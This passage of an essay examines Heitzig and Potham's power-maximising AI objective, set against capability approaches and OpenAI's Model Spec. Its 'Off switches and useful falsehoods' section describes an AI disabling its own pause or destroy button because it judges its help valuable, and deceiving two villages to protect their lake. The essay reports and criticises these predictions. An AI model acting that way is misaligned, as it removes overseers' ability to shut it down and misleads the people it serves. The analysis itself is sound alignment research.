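Suppose a person can choose between two doors, and each leads at random to one of two rooms, with four different rooms in total. By choosing the right door, the person has a 50% chance of reaching any particular room. Empowerment is 1 bit, because the choice of door determines which pair of rooms is possible. But if ζ = 2, the person's power is log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. If each door always led to just one of its rooms, the person could reach only two rooms, but their power would be 1 bit.

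Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. If one of four rooms opens at random whatever the person does, their power is log₂(4 × 0.25²) = −2 bits, as far below zero as full control would be above it. (This leaves out the goal of staying where one is, which would add 1 to the sum and keep the result from going below zero.)

The AI's predictions also depend on what people know. Unlocking a door does little for someone who believes it is locked, so the AI has a reason to tell them it is unlocked. A dummy button doesn't count as control, because it doesn't help anyone attain a goal.

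### When a menu gets too long

Suppose an AI can offer someone any number of options, *k*, each of which satisfies a different goal. Heitzig and Potham use a standard model of imperfect choice, in which the chance of picking the option one wants is:

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}$$

The larger β (beta) is, the fewer mistakes the person makes. A longer menu covers more goals but makes each one harder to attain. The person's power is highest when these two effects balance, which happens at:

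$$k = \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is about 6.4, so the best menu has six options. The table does not include discounting for delay.

| Options | Chance of picking the one wanted | Power (β = 2, ζ = 2) | Plain empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 0.6 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.1 bits | 2.6 bits |
| 12 | 40% | 1.0 bits | 3.6 bits |
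| 24 | 24% | 0.5 bits | 4.6 bits |

The match with the jam experiment, in which shoppers bought more from a table of 6 jams than from one of 24, is a coincidence, because β = 2 is only an illustrative value. The best menu has two options with β = 1 and 19 with β = 3, so designers would have to measure how often a particular person makes mistakes in a particular kind of decision.

The result also depends on ζ. If ζ were 1, every extra option would raise the person's power, although with β = 2 that power would never exceed 2.9 bits. So mistakes make a long menu worse only if the designers decide that a few reliable options are better than many unreliable ones.

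In this model, people always choose something, and choosing takes no effort. Many people in the overload experiments gave up before finding a good option. The model also treats every unwanted option as equally distracting, whereas real shoppers can easily ignore an obviously bad one.

Heitzig and Potham suggest letting β vary with the situation, which would bring the model closer to the evidence. An AI would then have a reason to make choices easier. If a clearer description of six options raised β from 2 to 3, the person's power would rise from 1.1 to 1.9 bits, more than any number of extra options could achieve at β = 2.

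But the corridor of 1,024 numbered cupboards is still a problem. With β = 2, it would score far lower than four good rooms if people rarely found the cupboard they wanted. However, the numbers make the right one easy to find. If people found it 90% of the time, the corridor would score log₂(1,024 × 0.9²) ≈ 9.7 bits, compared with 2 bits for four rooms that people could always reach.

As a further safeguard, Heitzig and Potham have the AI favor higher-scoring actions without always taking the top one, because they expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power. With the setting from their 2025 experiment, the AI would be 2⁵ = 32 times as likely to take one action as another that scores one bit lower. With a gap of eight bits, it would be about a trillion times as likely. This limits the harm from small errors in the measure, but it would hardly ever keep the AI from building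 the corridor.

### Asking before acting

An AI that expects people to make mistakes has a reason to check their orders. Suppose someone wants either A or B, and has a 10% chance of naming the wrong one each time they answer. The AI acts only if the order and all the confirmations agree, and otherwise it starts again. Each answer takes one step, and each step of delay makes reaching the goal worth 1% less.

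If the AI obeys immediately, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.891. Asking for confirmation once raises it to 0.964, and asking twice gives 0.958, so the AI asks once. If people made mistakes only 1% of the time, the AI would obey immediately. It would ask twice if they made mistakes 30% of the time, but at 50% it would obey immediately because their answers would carry no information.

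The AI also has a less welcome reason to ask questions before an irreversible action, which is that each question leaves the person with the choice for a little longer. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) sets out an earlier version of the objective, under which the AI asks more often the more it values people's future power. The AI does eventually obey, because a person whose orders it never carried out couldn't attain the goals behind them.

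The students who objected when an agent emailed a professor without asking would probably have welcomed being asked to confirm the email first. Confirmation requests would have helped the analysts who took on an agent's methodological preferences less, because they had made each choice themselves and would presumably have confirmed it.

For similar reasons, the AI would make binding promises about how it will behave. If a person knows that a certain button will always make a robot fetch the car, they can plan around it. Plain empowerment gives an AI no reason to make such promises, because it doesn't depend on what people believe the AI will do.

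### Protecting the least powerful

To combine the power of many people, Heitzig and Potham use:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

Here *h* stands for each person, and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the AI favours people with little power. Someone with no power adds 1 to the sum, while someone with a lot of power adds almost nothing. Because of the minus sign, a smaller sum gives the AI a higher score, so it does best by helping the people with the least power. An assistant with this objective would consider a bystander whom an assistant serving only its user would ignore.

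Suppose ξ = 1 and two people have 1 bit each, so the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them loses their last choice and falls to 0 bits, their term rises to 1. The total is then above 1 however powerful the other person becomes, so no gain to the second person can make up for the first person's loss. Trades are possible among people with more options. To make up for taking one of 100 options from someone, the AI would have to give two to another person with 100 options or five to someone with 200.

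This protection is much weaker when many people are involved. If 1,001 people have 1 bit each, the AI could take away one person's last choice and make up for it by giving each of the others about 0.0015 bits more. ξ would have to be about 30 to prevent such a trade no matter how much a billion other people gained. But with ξ that high, the AI would do very little for anyone except whoever had the least power.

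### Off switches and useful falsehoods

Heitzig and Potham also consider an AI that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. A working button adds to a person's power by giving them another option, but if they press it, they lose the AI's help. The AI usually leaves the pause button working because pausing is reversible. It usually disables the destroy button, because destruction is permanent, unless it thinks people are very unlikely to press it. An AI that considers its help valuable enough may disable the pause button too.

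The calculation assumes that the AI is helpful. But people are most likely to want to destroy an AI when they think it isn't, and an AI with a faulty model of the world could overestimate its own value. To guard against failures, Heitzig and Potham suggest having the AI plan for a small chance that it will become corrupted and start reducing people's power. This might give it a reason to leave the destroy button working, although an already corrupted AI could disable the button.

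The AI might also deceive people about each other. Suppose two villages share a lake, and each would limit its fishing only if it believed the other would retaliate against overfishing. Neither would actually retaliate, and if both villages knew this, they would empty the lake and lose many of their options. The AI could therefore increase their power by convincing each village that the other would retaliate.

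Heitzig and Potham reply that the AI would do these things only when doing so increased people's combined power, so it isn't clear that the actions are undesirable. But this reply depends on their measure of power being right, and these cases are a reason to doubt that. By the definition Sharma and colleagues used in their study of Claude conversations, making people's beliefs less accurate disempowers them, even if it saves the fish.

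Their other suggestion is better. Designers could penalise the AI for any gap between how people expect others to behave and how the AI predicts they will. The AI would then have a reason to tell each village what it knows about the other. Designers would still have to decide how large to make the penalty compared with the value of a lake full of fish.

Most of these predictions come from very small mathematical models or informal arguments. In the 2025 paper's only experiment, a robot shared a small grid with a simulated human who was behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. A robot that maximised plain empowerment might well have done the same, so the experiment doesn't test the new objective's distinctive features. Heitzig and Potham themselves call for independent researchers to look for failures.

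### How well it fits the human evidence

The new measure accounts for some kinds of temptation. Weak-Willed Willy, who nearly always ends up in the pub, has four options every evening, but when he intends to do one of the three kinds of work, he has only a 20% chance of doing it. With ζ = 2, he has about 0.16 bits of power, while Resolute Regina has 2. If the pub closed and his chance of doing each kind of work rose to 90%, his power would rise to about 1.3 bits. An AI that maximised his power would therefore have a reason to close the pub, whether or not he wanted it closed.

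The measure doesn't include the effort of resisting temptation. A diner who craves cake but always manages to order salad can attain either goal, so cake on the menu adds a full bit of power, even though the diner might prefer a restaurant without it.

The objective also omits how control feels. A working button that stops a loud noise adds to someone's power even if they never press it, which fits the finding that such a button helped people cope. But the objective doesn't count the relief the button gives them, the guilt of parents who have to decide whether to end a child's treatment, or the preference of the people who would pay to have someone else choose a lottery for them.

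The objective's most serious omission is how much each goal is worth. Suppose a villager has a 50% chance of catching malaria whatever they do. If health and illness are the only possible goals, the villager's power is log₂(0.5² + 0.5²) = −1 bit. Getting rid of malaria raises it to 0 bits. This measure improves on plain empowerment, which would be zero before and after. But making sure everyone caught malaria would also raise the villager's power to 0 bits. The AI would have a reason to prefer health only because healthy people can attain more of their other goals.

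A better list of goals might help. Heitzig and Potham hope to draw one from what language models have learned about the goals people generally have, without collecting data on individuals. They acknowledge that the list could distort the results. If it had one entry for seeing a friend and 200 for painting the bedroom in different shades, the AI would have far more reason to stock up on paint than to help someone see a friend.

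Even a good list wouldn't protect people from an AI that changed what they wanted. The sum covers all possible goals equally, so someone's power stays the same if the AI talks them out of one goal and into another. The objective neither rewards nor penalizes the AI for doing this.

### A floor instead of a maximum

Designers could give the AI another objective and use the power measure only to limit what it may do. Suppose a couple asks an assistant to help them buy a house that would take most of their savings. An assistant that maximised their power might try to talk them out of it. One that only had to keep their power above a set minimum could help, as long as the purchase left them enough money for emergencies.

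In one version that Heitzig and Potham describe, the AI infers what its user wants and helps with that, but may take an action only if people's expected long-term power is at least as high as it would be if today's level lasted. The action can reduce their power temporarily if later gains make up for the loss. For example, suppose a full-time course halves a student's options for a year. If the designers choose a moderate penalty for uneven power over time, and later years count almost as much as earlier ones, the course would have to double the student's options for about two years afterwards to make up for that year.

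This floor applies to everyone's combined power, so whether the assistant could help the couple might depend on what happened to strangers. A separate floor for each person would avoid this, but if it were set at the couple's current level of power, the assistant might have to refuse to help them. A lower floor would let them give up options for a home while still preventing the assistant from leaving them destitute.

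Guaranteeing people a minimum level of control also fits the evidence better than maximizing their control, because control has mostly helped people in bad situations. Martha Nussbaum's capability thresholds follow a similar logic.

The height of the floor matters because a floor at today's level protects a rich person's many options but does nothing for someone who has hardly any. When no action can satisfy the floor, for example because a flood will destroy a town whatever the AI does, the AI needs a rule for choosing the least harmful action. The AI can still misunderstand what its user wants, but the floor limits the resulting harm.

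### Learning some of the goals

The AI could also start with equal weights on all goals and adjust them as it learns about the person. Suppose an assistant can unlock either room B or rooms A, C and D. With no information, it gives each room a weight of 25%, so it unlocks A, C and D. If it becomes more than 50% confident that the person wants B, it unlocks B instead.

Heitzig and Potham point out that designers could adjust how fast the AI learns and forgets. An AI that learned quickly would behave much like an ordinary assistant, and one that forgot quickly would go back to keeping many goals attainable. If the designers kept every goal's weight above zero, the AI would also avoid the worst failure in the grid experiments, where the true goal was missing from the assistant's list.

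If the couple have talked for years about wanting a home of their own, the assistant could give that goal a large weight, which would make the house easier to justify. But the assistant would also learn from people who have stopped wanting what they can't have. Learning more slowly would protect these people better, but it would make the assistant less useful to people whose behaviour does show what they want.

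### Judging options by the lives they allow

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) builds on the work of Sen and Nussbaum instead of information theory. It starts with every way of living open to a person, then picks out those that keep the person above a minimum level of each basic capability. An AI must never leave someone without any such way of living.

This first condition is deliberately weak. It allows an AI to reduce the number of acceptable lives if the person gets something worthwhile in return and at least one acceptable life remains. London and Heidari therefore add a second condition to protect the person's considered plans for their life.

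They don't assume that people can rate a life with a single number. Suppose someone cares about their career and their family, and three lives are open to them. The first scores 8 for career and 3 for family, the second 5 and 7, and the third 4 and 6. The second life is better than the third in both respects, so the person has no reason to choose the third. But neither of the first two is better than the other in both respects, so an assistant should keep both available. Adding a thousand lives like the third would raise plain empowerment by more than eight bits without giving the person anything they had reason to want.

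London and Heidari also distinguish people's considered values from their passing preferences. Picking a pencil on a whim hardly matters, but making an important choice that goes against one's own values is a failure of agency. The couple's assistant would therefore need to know whether owning a home is part of the life they want or a passing idea they got from a television programme.

People may also choose to live below one of the thresholds. Someone who loves their work may want to work longer hours than are good for them. The important thing is that they could stop, and London and Heidari think that respect for their plans counts against forcing them to take time off.

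Heitzig and Potham object that this approach requires a deep understanding of what things mean to people, and that the list of basic capabilities is hard to compile. The first objection is much weaker now, because language models can predict that seeing a friend usually matters more to people than choosing a shade of paint. Heitzig and Potham themselves use such models to list goals and provide information about social norms. The second objection remains, since knowing what people value doesn't settle which capabilities everyone is entitled to.

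London and Heidari offer their framework as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and engineers, not as something for an AI to compute, and they expect serious technical and ethical problems if anyone tries to automate it. A design team could use it to ask whether a product leaves its users with lives they have reason to want, but it wouldn't determine an assistant's next action.

### One value among several

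A company can also tell a language model in plain English to support people's agency, alongside other goals. OpenAI does this in the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that in October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

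According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Because it includes understanding, this goal is broader than control over outcomes. The analysts in the farming trial could pick either method, but many never heard a good case for the one their agent opposed. An assistant that followed this guidance well would have presented that case.

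OpenAI's Model Spec is founded on faithfulness to human intent, so the model has to work out what people want. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that limits how far the model should take this. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it and help them think it over, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as their decision. Similarly, it could warn the couple about the cost of repairs and then help them buy the house.

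The Spec also more directly addresses the two most troubling predictions about Heitzig and Potham's AI. Its honesty guidance is a reason not to trick two villages into protecting their lake. The Spec also tells models to support attempts to correct them or shut them down, so a model shouldn't disable its own off switch on the grounds that people need its help. These rules apply whether or not honesty or a working off switch would give people more options.

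The drawback, as Mowshowitz points out, is that the values often conflict. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about hard cases. Someone who asks an assistant every day whether to leave their partner may want a verdict, but help in making up their own mind might serve their agency better. The Spec has no formula for how much of one value to give up for another. Heitzig and Potham's objective has one, but its results depend on numbers such as ζ and ξ that the designers have to choose.
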